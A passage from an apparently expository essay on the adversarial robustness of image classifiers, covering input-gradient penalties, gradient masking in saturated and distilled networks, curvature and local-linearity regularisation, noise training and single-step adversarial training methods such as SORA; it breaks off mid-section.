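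Strictly, cross-entropy only approaches zero, because the softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly 1. But the gradient shrinks with the loss. In the identity ∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y), the error vector p − y has an ℓ2 length of at most √2 × L, so

‖∇ₓL‖₂ ≤ √2 × L × (spectral norm of J)

If the loss is 0.001 and the spectral norm is 100, the gradient norm is at most 0.14. A network that fits its data almost perfectly therefore has a nearly flat loss at most of its training samples, unless its logits are extremely steep.

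Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found an extreme case in networks that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. They trained the networks without any defence. They picked 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that a small ResNet classified correctly, and attacked them with PGD. At the first step, the input gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. A gradient penalty would also have been zero on these images, so it could not have improved the network there.

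The exact zeros come from rounding. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. With two classes, once the correct logit leads by more than about 104, the computer rounds the wrong class's probability to 0 and the right class's to 1, so p − y becomes 0. Standard attacks then have no gradient to follow. Mahmood and colleagues avoided this by attacking a loss based on the difference between the logits, which does not saturate this way. Attack success varied widely between models, especially after printing and scanning, so a zero gradient was little help in identifying which models were safe.

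The number of zero gradients also depended on how easy the task was. When the same architecture was trained on a dataset with many borderline marks, only 179 of 1,000 clear bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step.

### A steep wall next to a flat spot

A model with a single input shows how misleading the gradient can be. Let the correct class have probability 1/(1 + exp(−s(x − b))), where s is the slope of the logit and b is the decision boundary, and put the sample at x = 1. One model has a gentle slope and a distant boundary, and the other has a steep slope and a close boundary:

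| | Gentle model | Steep model |
|---|---|---|
| Slope s | 1 | 100 |
| Boundary b | 0 | 0.9 |
| Loss at the sample | 0.313 | 0.00005 |
| Size of the gradient at the sample | 0.269 | 0.0045 |
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 0.1 |
| Predicted rise in loss after moving 0.1 towards the boundary | 0.027 | 0.0005 |
| Actual rise | 0.028 | 0.693 |

The steep model's gradient is about 59 times smaller, yet its boundary is so much closer that an attacker needs to move the sample only a tenth as far. In the earlier one-input example, a higher weight also shrank the gradient, but the boundary stayed where it was.

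The steep model easily meets two of the three conditions that together guarantee robustness: a large loss gap and a small gradient. It fails the third, a small linearisation error, because at a radius of 0.1 the error is nearly as large as the loss gap.

Training with the gradient penalty would favor the steep model. With λ set to 1 and a sample of the other class added at x = −1, which both models classify correctly, the average loss plus the squared penalty is 0.386 for the gentle model and 0.00003 for the steep one. As the slope grows, this total approaches zero for any boundary between the two samples, even one right beside a sample, so the boundary's position hardly affects the objective once the model is steep enough.

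A penalty on the logit's slope would be larger for the steep model, where the slope is 100, than for the gentle one, where it is 1. But it would miss a network whose logits are flat at the sample and steep nearby.

### The saturated networks of 2017

Nayebi and Ganguli deliberately built flat networks in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017). They considered penalising the Jacobian but thought it would take too much computation for large networks, so they penalised each unit for operating outside the flat part of its activation function. A sigmoid unit, whose output runs smoothly from 0 to 1, is flat at both ends of its range, and a ReLU is flat wherever its output is zero. A unit in its flat part is called saturated and barely responds to small changes in its input.

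On MNIST, the results looked better than those of adversarial training. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25, accuracy was:

| Network | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0% | 81.71% | 94.43% |
| ReLU | 0.41% | 91.04% | 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 5.62% | 83.83% | 98.45% |

The saturated networks also withstood most attacks that took many steps. In one case, Nayebi and Ganguli spent 30 million iterations trying to turn a 3 into a 7, and the network never gave the wrong answer.

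Nayebi and Ganguli also moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another and measured how fast the class probabilities changed. In an ordinary network, the rate of change varied fairly smoothly. In a saturated network, it was close to zero for most of the way, with sharp peaks where the predicted class changed. They thought this flatness probably protected the networks, because a gradient-following attack would have trouble crossing it. The measurement also fits a less reassuring explanation, in which the probabilities change steeply beyond the flat region but the gradient inside it is too small to guide the attack there.

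A few days later, Brendel and Bethge (2017) argued for that account in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained their own saturated networks on MNIST and reproduced the apparent robustness. In the saturated sigmoid network, every entry of the input gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images, so FGSM left these images and their classifications unchanged. The few nonzero entries were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, small enough to be rounding errors.

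To get usable gradients, they computed them on a slightly less saturated copy of the network. Softening a sigmoid whose output is nearly 0 or 1 barely changes the output, but it makes the slope large enough for the computer to represent. They tested the resulting images on the original saturated network:

| Saturated network | Clean images | FGSM, raw gradients | FGSM, stable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
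| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

One step in a sensible direction defeated almost all of the apparent robustness. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not rule out differences between their networks and those of Nayebi and Ganguli. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical artefact. That claim seems too modest, because the replication matched the original closely and the attack's failure after 30 million iterations is suspicious. The attack's formula places no limit on how far the image may move, so a 3 can become a picture of a 7.

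### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation had already failed for a similar reason. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues wanted to reduce the gradients that attackers use, much as the gradient penalty does. They rejected double backpropagation because it constrains the network only very near the training examples, and because they thought it required too much computation.

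Papernot and colleagues train a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then use its probabilities as labels to train a second network with the same architecture, also at temperature T. These probabilities contain more information than plain labels. An image might be labelled 60% a 7 and 40% a 1. They hoped that such labels would stop the second network from fitting its samples too tightly. They set the temperature back to 1 when the second network is in use.

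Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns logits about 100 times larger to reach confident probabilities. On MNIST, the average ℓ1 norm of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at T = 100. When the temperature returns to 1, these logits are no longer divided, so the softmax saturates.

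Suppose the correct class leads by 5 logits in an ordinary two-class network. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.007, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the lead to 500 and makes the logits 100 times steeper with respect to the input. The wrong class's probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. This makes the error vector zero, so the input gradient of the loss is also zero.

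Dividing all the logits by 100 restores the gradient and leaves every adversarial example in place. Saturation can therefore keep an attack from finding these examples without removing them.

Distillation originally stopped an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, using the gradients of the logits. The attack had a success rate of only 0.45% against the distilled network because it gave equal weight to changes in every logit, including those too far below the largest to affect the prediction. The distilled network's larger logits made this worse. Carlini and Wagner used the gradients of the probabilities instead, divided the logits by T to stop these gradients from vanishing, and changed how the attack chose pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

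The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images for an ordinary network. This leaves no evidence that distillation protects networks, though it doesn't show that distillation weakens them, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), suggests why the training itself did not help either. Distillation was supposed to prevent a kind of overfitting that leaves blind spots in a highly non-linear network. But if adversarial examples come mostly from networks being locally linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues believed, preventing that overfitting would not remove them.

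Distillation can still seem robust when tested only against weak attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez, who used it as a baseline for the gradient penalty, noted that it resists white-box FGSM but not every attack.

### Gradient masking and how to detect it

Saturation is one cause of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) quotes a definition by Papernot and others, under which a defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. Such gradients can be small, but they can also be large and point in useless directions, or change at random each time the network runs.

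Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design. It can occur when an operation has no proper derivative or is numerically unstable, when the defence is random, or when the computation is so long that gradients vanish or explode on the way back to the input. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented without proof as robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and better attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

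When a gradient-based attack fails on a flat network, either there is no adversarial example within the radius or the attack failed to find one. A gradient penalty makes it harder to tell which, because it shrinks the input gradients that such attacks follow. Several checks can help tell the two cases apart.

Gradient-free attacks are an obvious way to check for misleading gradients. An attacker with full access to the network can ignore its gradients, so full-access attacks should do at least as well as attacks that use only its outputs. If they do worse, the gradients are probably misleading. Similarly, if a gradient-based attack finds no misclassified point, trying 100,000 random points within the same radius should find none either. Many-step attacks should also do at least as well as single-step ones.

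An attacker can also get around useless gradients by transferring adversarial examples from another network. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, a step with no useful derivative. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a direct attack designed for it. Adversarial examples made for an adversarially trained network without the encoding lowered this to 67%. A direct attack should do at least as well as transferred examples, and Athalye and colleagues later built one that lowered accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

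Increasing the radius is another easy check. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 1 can replace any image with any other, so every classifier should end up at 0% accuracy. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples that must exist. Mahmood and colleagues saw this with some of their ballot networks, which kept part of their accuracy even when the attack had no limit.

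*Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, and attributes the apparent robustness of one such compressor, Hyperprior, to gradient masking. Changing the attack radius changes the region the attack may search, but not the gradients. The paper argues that if an attack consistently succeeds at a large radius, any robustness that remains at a smaller radius is more likely to be real. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but small spikes in the loss can trap an attack close to the image even if it makes good progress over longer distances.

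### A defence that withstood AutoAttack

The 2024 defence *Ensemble everything everywhere* shows how a sample can lie on a flat spot and still be easy to misclassify. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, trains classifiers on several layers of the network and combines their predictions with CrossMax, a rule that limits the influence of any single layer. It did well under AutoAttack without adversarial training. An attack with no limit on how much it could change the image could also turn a blank image into something resembling the target class, which suggested that the gradients were guiding the attack in a meaningful direction.

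In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) still found severe gradient masking. They plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the input space, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example. The surface was full of spikes and small local minima, any of which could stop an attack. Most of the spikes disappeared when they held the defence's random choices fixed. Averaging over many random choices made the surface fairly smooth at large scale but left small spikes.

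They also tested the original attack on a modified network, whose last layer they had retrained so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failure to find an adversarial example does not show that none exists.

Their own attack used known techniques. Its main trick was to find adversarial examples for a version of the network that replaced CrossMax with a plain average and then transfer them to the real one. At a radius of 8/255, accuracy on 100 images fell as they added each improvement:

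| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Accuracy fell to 10.9% and 13.6% when the better of this attack and a separately developed one was used for each image. Because they come from only 100 images, these figures could be off by several points, but not by enough to support the original claim.

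Attacks can also be implemented incorrectly. The creator of the defence found a bug in an earlier version of this evaluation. It allowed changes up to ten times larger than the permitted radius, which made the defence look even weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program, which seems sensible for anyone who reports robust accuracy.

The case is a reason not to rely on AutoAttack alone when testing gradient penalties, but it does not overturn the best results. The penalised Swin Transformer has smooth activation functions and no randomness, and transferred examples reduced its accuracy less than direct attacks did, so its accuracy under AutoAttack is less likely to be the result of masking. Adversarial training does not rule out masking either. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work reporting that masking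 led to overestimates of robustness under certain settings in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training. It also finds that no single procedure detects masking in every kind of system.

### Can training satisfy the penalty with steps?

Even without saturation or rounding, a network could satisfy the gradient penalty with a staircase-shaped function, flat around every training sample and steep in between. The penalty acts only at the samples, and a large network has more than enough capacity to build such steps. Varga and colleagues raise this objection against their own method. In slides for the talk *Gradient regularization in discriminative and generative models*, Varga (2017) introduces the problem under the heading "Wait, this is not supposed to work!"

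They reply that gradient descent has trouble finding these functions and instead makes the network smoother everywhere. They tested this on a curve they could plot, using 100 training points from sin(5x), for x between −1 and 1, with random noise added to the outputs. A ReLU network with five hidden layers learned the curve with a penalty on its slope at those 100 points.

As λ increased, the learned curve became smoother both at the points and between them. At λ = 0.03, the mean squared error on clean test points was about a tenth of what it was without a penalty. At λ = 1, it was about 30 times the error without a penalty, because the curve had become too flat to follow the sine. Very large values of λ produced a sawtooth whose slope at the samples was still high. Training had failed to reduce the penalty, even though a staircase would have made it almost zero.

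The network was large enough to form a staircase. Varga and colleagues checked this by giving every training point a twin with the same output, 0.001 to its right, so that the network had to learn a tiny plateau at each point. It learned them, so something about training must have kept it from finding the steps when only the penalty encouraged flatness.

The ReLU may be part of the explanation. As the comparison of activation functions showed, gradient descent on the penalty gets no signal to move the point where a ReLU switches on or off, so it has no direct way to build a small plateau around the sample. It can shrink the weights that make the function steep, but those weights usually affect the function over a much wider area. This would fit Varga's description of the penalty as "smarter weight decay".

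Varga and colleagues also found that the penalty changed the total size of the network's weights on MNIST, which they take as support for a global effect. Without weight decay, a stronger penalty made the weights smaller, but with weight decay it made them larger, up to the point where accuracy collapsed. This evidence is ambiguous because a network also needs larger weights to become steeper and more confident, like the steep logistic model.

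The reply is fairly convincing about accuracy, because the penalty raised test accuracy in most of the experiments. If it usually produced staircases, it would probably do little for new images, which fall between the training samples.

Varga and colleagues measured accuracy and squared error but ran no attacks, so their results do not settle robustness. A test image is a typical new sample, while an attacker looks for the worst point within the radius. A function can be smooth along almost every path between natural images and still change steeply in a direction in which natural images never vary. The sine experiment cannot reveal this problem, because its 100 points lie on a line of length 2, where neighbouring samples are about 0.02 apart and constrain the function from both sides. An MNIST digit has 784 dimensions, and most directions from it lead to no other sample.

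Gradient descent can find functions with flat regions separated by steep rises under other conditions too. Nayebi and Ganguli's saturation penalty led to them, and ordinary training on an easy task gave the ballot networks zero gradients at correctly classified images. Single-step adversarial training did something similar on ImageNet, where the network kept much of its resistance to FGSM after its robustness to PGD had collapsed. The Swin Transformer trained with the explicit penalty did not collapse, so gradient descent evidently avoided such a function. No theory yet predicts when gradient descent will avoid these functions, and the only way to find out is to attack the trained network.

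## How can the loss be kept flat across a neighbourhood?

A gradient penalty controls the slope of the loss at the training samples but not how quickly that slope changes nearby. Other training methods also control the loss around the samples. Some penalise the curvature of the loss or its deviation from a straight line. Others train on inputs altered at random or by a quick attack. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2022, so their accuracies are out of date. Only the results for a method called SORA, from 2026, are recent.

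### What curvature adds to the loss

A second-order expansion adds a curvature term to the straight-line prediction:

L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL(x) · v + ½ vᵀHv

The Hessian H contains the second derivative of the loss with respect to each pair of input values, so for a CIFAR-10 image it is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction, which is positive where the loss bends upwards.

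If ν is the largest eigenvalue and the change v has length r, the curvature term is at most ½νr². The first-order prediction therefore underestimates the loss by at most a when r is no more than √(2a/ν). With ν = 60, the underestimate is at most 0.1 for r up to 0.058. Cutting ν to 15 doubles that distance.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, assume that the quadratic formula is exact and bound the length of the shortest ℓ2 change that closes the loss gap c. With g for the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, the lower bound is

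(g/ν) × ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 )

This is the distance r at which gr + ½νr² reaches c. For the invented sample from earlier, with a gap c of 0.8, a gradient norm g of 2 and a curvature ν of 60, it is 0.133, the same as the guaranteed radius. The upper bound replaces g with the slope along the eigenvector of ν, since an attacker can always move in that direction.

The two bounds are close if the gradient points roughly along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between these two directions averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. For the invented sample, the upper bound is 0.150 with a cosine of 0.43 and 0.136 with a cosine of 0.90. In this simplified setting, the gap, the gradient and the largest eigenvalue almost determine how far the attacker has to move the input.

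Real networks are not exactly quadratic. The logits of a ReLU network have no curvature at all except at the creases, so second derivatives at a single point can miss most of the bending. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measure curvature over a finite distance h, by comparing two gradients:

Hz ≈ ( ∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x) ) / h

### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this estimate to compare ResNet-18 networks before and after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. The eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, were much smaller after fine-tuning. Only a few of the 3,072 had been large before it.

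Lower curvature also made one-step attacks nearly as effective as multi-step ones. At a radius of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, the gradient changes little between steps, so recomputing it barely strengthens the attack.

To find out whether the lower curvature causes the robustness, they penalised curvature without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds this term to the loss:

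‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

Here z is the vector of the gradient's signs, scaled to length 1. Averaging ‖Hz‖² over random directions would give the sum of the squared eigenvalues but take many backward passes, so CURE uses only z, a direction that is likely to have high curvature.

CURE compares two gradients of the loss, whereas Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty compares two values of the loss. CURE's penalty is therefore zero on a straight slope, however steep. In the narrow valley with loss 0.1 + 500t², the slope changes by 10 over a distance of 0.01 wherever the sample lies, so the penalty is about 100 even very close to the bottom.

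The penalty depends on the step size h. In the steep one-input model from the previous section, the decision boundary is 0.1 away from the sample. If h is 0.1 and the step goes towards the boundary, the slope changes from 0.0045 to 50 and the penalty is about 2,500. If h is 0.01, the penalty is only 0.00006, because the step ends before the slope rises sharply.

The paper gives h = 1.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, which would change each value by only 0.03 of a level. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same h would change each value by about 7 levels, close to the attack radius of 8. The 0-to-1 scale seems more plausible, but anyone reusing the setting should check it.

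With 20 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, CURE gave the following accuracies. The attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients left it at 44.5%, so there was little sign of gradient masking. The experiment is good evidence that low curvature helps cause robustness, but low curvature does not account for all of it, since CURE remained 4 to 7 points behind adversarial training.

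The penalty takes two backward passes to compute, compared with about ten for a strong attack, and fine-tuning needs far fewer epochs than training from scratch. But CURE measures curvature in only one direction and at one distance. The sum of squared eigenvalues fell during training, which suggests that the benefit spreads to other directions, though the penalty doesn't guarantee this.

### A bound from the input Hessian

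A workshop paper by Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, adds curvature explicitly to Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee. For two classes, let f be the lead of the predicted class. No change smaller than the following distance can alter the prediction, for any choice of R:

min( R, f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖\* + ½R × K) )

K is the largest operator norm of the Hessian of f within distance R, which is the fastest rate at which the gradient of f changes there. For the invented sample at R = 0.133, the denominator is 2 + 4 = 6 and the quotient is also 0.133, compared with 0.1 from Hein and Andriushchenko's version.

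Mustafa and colleagues cannot search the whole ball for K at every training step, so they use the operator norm at the sample itself, which assumes that the curvature is similar nearby. To estimate this norm, they start from a random unit vector v and take ten gradient steps that increase ‖Hv‖. Each step needs only the product Hv, which takes about as much computation as backpropagation. The training loss then includes the gradient norm and the estimated operator norm for every wrong class.

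With ten classes, that makes 90 steps per image, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would be nearly 10,000. The tests covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. On MNIST, the Hessian term did about as well as a gradient penalty and adversarial training up to a radius of 4 (presumably in the ℓ2 norm), and it beat the gradient penalty at larger radii. On Fashion-MNIST, it also beat the gradient penalty but lost to adversarial training up to the same radius. The theorem is more valuable than these preliminary results, but it does not certify the trained networks, because nobody has measured K throughout the ball.

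Explicit curvature penalties still make training about four times slower, according to Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They argue that a larger learning rate can reduce input curvature with almost no slowdown. They tested whether explanations of a network's predictions stay stable under attack, so it is still unknown whether the predictions themselves become more robust.

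### Searching for the worst linearisation error

Curvature at a point matters to a defender only because of the error it causes further away. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise that error directly:

γ(ε, x) = the largest value of | L(x + v) − L(x) − ∇ₓL(x) · v | for any v within radius ε

This is the linearisation error ω(ε), except that it also counts places where the loss falls below the prediction. Their method is called local linearity regularisation, or LLR. For each batch, it works as follows:

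1. It starts from a random change within the radius.
2. It takes a few gradient steps that increase the linearisation error, and moves the change back inside the radius whenever it leaves.
3. It adds two terms to the loss: the error at the point it has found, and the size of the first-order rise |∇ₓL(x) · v| for the same change.

The first-order term may look essential, because a steep straight slope has no linearisation error. But cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, which limits how steep a straight slope can be. If the first-order prediction rises by s in one direction, it falls by s in the opposite direction, and the true loss there is at most L(x) − s + γ. Since this cannot be negative, s is at most L(x) + γ. The loss anywhere within the radius is therefore at most

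2 × ( L(x) + γ )

With a loss of 0.05 and a γ of 0.1, the upper bound is 0.3, well below the loss of 0.69 needed for a mistake. Qin and colleagues prove a related bound using an approximation to the Hessian.

By the same argument, a more linear loss can help, even though Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks that are too linear. An attacker gains from a linear loss only if its slope is steep, and a low, non-negative loss that is nearly linear in every direction cannot be steep, because it would fall below zero in the downhill direction.

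In practice, the first-order term still improved results. Without it, accuracy under attack fell from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.00% to 41.30% on ImageNet.

The CIFAR-10 comparison used a WideResNet with a smooth activation function and a radius of 8/255. The untargeted attack takes 200 steps from each of 20 random starts. The multi-targeted attack runs a separate search towards every class and succeeds if any search does.

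| Training | Clean images | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training was slightly ahead of LLR under the weaker attack and 3 points behind under the stronger one. The stronger attack lowered LLR's accuracy by only 2 points because, on a nearly linear loss surface, an attack's first attempt achieves most of the possible increase in loss. The CURE network in this table was a new one, and the network published with CURE did worse under the multi-targeted attack, at 37.57%.

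On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR correctly classified 72.70% of clean images and 47.00% of attacked ones, compared with 69.20% and 39.70% after adversarial training. LLR training took 7 hours on 128 Google TPU cores, while adversarial training took 36 hours. The accuracies were measured on 1,000 images using only the untargeted attack, because the multi-targeted attack would have taken days.

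The speed-up is partly due to a slow baseline. On ImageNet, LLR used two search steps, while adversarial training used 30. Qin and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was almost as robust with 4 steps as with 16 (45.91% versus 46.14% robust accuracy). LLR's best CIFAR-10 network needed 15 search steps, so LLR does not always require little computation.

At 16/255 on ImageNet, both methods kept about 6% accuracy under attack, but LLR's clean accuracy was lower, at 51.20% compared with 64.10% for the other method. The ceiling above requires the true γ, and a search of a few steps can only underestimate it. LLR therefore gives no certificate, and a network trained with it still has to be tested against strong attacks.

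### Training with random noise

Random noise covers a neighbourhood with much less computation, since it needs no search and no extra gradients. In 1995, Christopher Bishop showed that training with small input noise amounts to adding a penalty on derivatives.

Suppose the noise η on each input value is independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The gradient term averages to zero, as explained earlier. The curvature term ½ηᵀHη is half the sum of Hᵢⱼηᵢηⱼ over all pairs of input values. The products of two different noise values average to zero, and the squares average to σ², which leaves only the diagonal of H:

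average of L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + ½σ² × trace(H)

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and also the sum of the eigenvalues. Whether it acts as a gradient penalty depends on the loss. For a network with one output f and the squared error ½(f − y)²,

trace(H) = ‖∇f‖² + (f − y) × trace(∇²f)

The first part is a gradient penalty on the output. The second part is zero if f is linear or fits the label exactly. It also averages to zero if f(x) equals the average label for inputs like x, because the errors f − y then cancel. Bishop's equivalence relies on this last case, in which training with noise penalises ‖∇f‖² with weight σ²/2.

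For cross-entropy with two classes, let p be the probability of the correct class and m its lead in the logits. Then

trace(H) = p(1 − p) × ‖∇m‖² − (1 − p) × trace(∇²m)

The squared input gradient of the loss is (1 − p)² × ‖∇m‖². At p = 0.98, the first part of the trace is 49 times larger, so the noise penalty shrinks more slowly than the loss-gradient penalty as the network becomes more confident. The two penalties agree on average if the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels. In that case, the second part of the trace cancels, and the average squared gradient is p(1 − p) × ‖∇m‖², which equals the first part.

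Training with random noise limits the average rise in loss across directions, but an attacker needs only one direction in which the loss rises sharply. Suppose the loss at a CIFAR-10 sample has zero input gradient, and its Hessian has one eigenvalue of 60 and 3,071 eigenvalues of zero. A change of length 0.1 along the curved direction raises the loss by 0.3. Random noise of the same typical length raises it by an average of only 0.0001, because on average 1/3,072 of its squared length lies along that direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found only a few large eigenvalues, which suggests that real networks are closer to this case than to one with equal curvature in every direction.

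Negative eigenvalues also cancel positive ones in the trace, so a sample with eigenvalues of 60 and −60 has a trace of zero. CURE avoids this by squaring the eigenvalues.

### Why single-step adversarial training collapses

FGSM training looks for a direction that raises the loss, and it needs only one extra gradient. But the FGSM step finds a high loss only where the loss surface is nearly linear, and training can destroy that linearity. Robustness to PGD then drops to almost zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it resembles the collapse of the FGSM-trained Swin Transformer.

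FGSM training lowers the loss at the end of a step of fixed length, so a bump in the loss can form between the sample and that endpoint. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM steps of different lengths. The network classified 38.17% of images correctly at 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. The two longer steps did less damage than the shortest because they passed over the bump. PGD, which can stop on the bump, reduced accuracy to 0.19% at 3/255.

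Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, found that the linearisation error jumped just as robustness collapsed. Qin and colleagues measured a γ of around 10 after training with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 with four or more. The networks trained with one or two steps had 0% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 44.50% when the two-step search maximised the linearisation error instead of the loss. This comparison is stronger evidence than the timing because it shows that preserving linearity can prevent the collapse.

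GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, preserves linearity with a penalty of

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

where η is random noise within the attack radius. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, and it ignores their lengths. It requires double backpropagation. In Li and Yu's CIFAR-10 tests, an epoch took 1.3 minutes with FGSM training, 3.3 with GradAlign and 5.4 with seven-step PGD. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%, 44.1% and 43.4%.

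Li and Yu instead penalise the linearisation error at the point a single-step attack reaches. This took 1.5 minutes per epoch and gave 44.3%. Their claim to match ten-step training at 3% of the computation depends partly on training for 30 epochs instead of 100. Per epoch, the figure was about 11%.

GradAlign compares gradients only in a random direction, and it can fail. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty weights, and the best network reached only 8.65% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

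### SORA

SORA changes the length of the attack step instead of penalising curvature. Let p be the vector of the gradient's signs and α the step size, so that the attack moves the input by αp. The slope along p is ‖∇ₓL‖₁ at the start and p · g′ at the end, where g′ is the gradient at the altered input. In a quadratic model, the slope changes at a constant rate, so the loss peaks where the slope reaches zero:

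α\* = α / ( 1 − p · g′ / ‖∇ₓL‖₁ )

If a step of 8/255 reduces the slope to a quarter of its starting value, the peak is at 10.7/255. If the slope at the end of the step is just as steep but points downwards, the step has passed the peak, which is at 4/255. If the slope has not fallen, the model has no peak and the attack uses the largest step allowed.

Ordinary single-step training provides both gradients if backpropagation is extended by one layer to reach the input. To save computation, SORA applies a running average of the slope ratio from earlier batches to the next batch. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and α\*.

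The angle between the same two gradients gives an early warning of collapse. In one run, its cosine began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

On PathMNIST at 8/255, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two other single-step methods stayed below 2%. On CIFAR-10, however, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 48.64%, about the same as the 48.73% for N-FGSM, a simpler method that adds larger random noise before the step.

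The length of the step mattered more than its random variation in Teymourian and colleagues' PathMNIST tests, although they stress the value of variation. Removing the adaptive length lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random draw lowered it only to 45.35%. They also present SORA as needing no tuning for each dataset, and one group of settings did work across their datasets, but accuracy ranged from 19.90% to 46.85% in a sweep of other settings on PathMNIST.

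SORA adds almost no computation to single-step training, but it uses one average step length for every image in a batch, so it can miss a bump in the loss around an individual sample. Its PathMNIST accuracy was about 10 points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD, so PGD missed many adversarial examples.

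## Does a robust classifier need its samples at local minima?

A robust classifier does not need its samples at local minima of the loss. A sample is safe if the loss stays too low for a wrong answer everywhere within the perturbation radius, even if the sample is not at the lowest point. The samples of real robust networks are mostly not at minima either. On clean images, the adversarially trained Swin-B of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had a far smaller average gradient than the ordinary network, but the average was not zero.

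### Zero gradient without a minimum

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, whether the point is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

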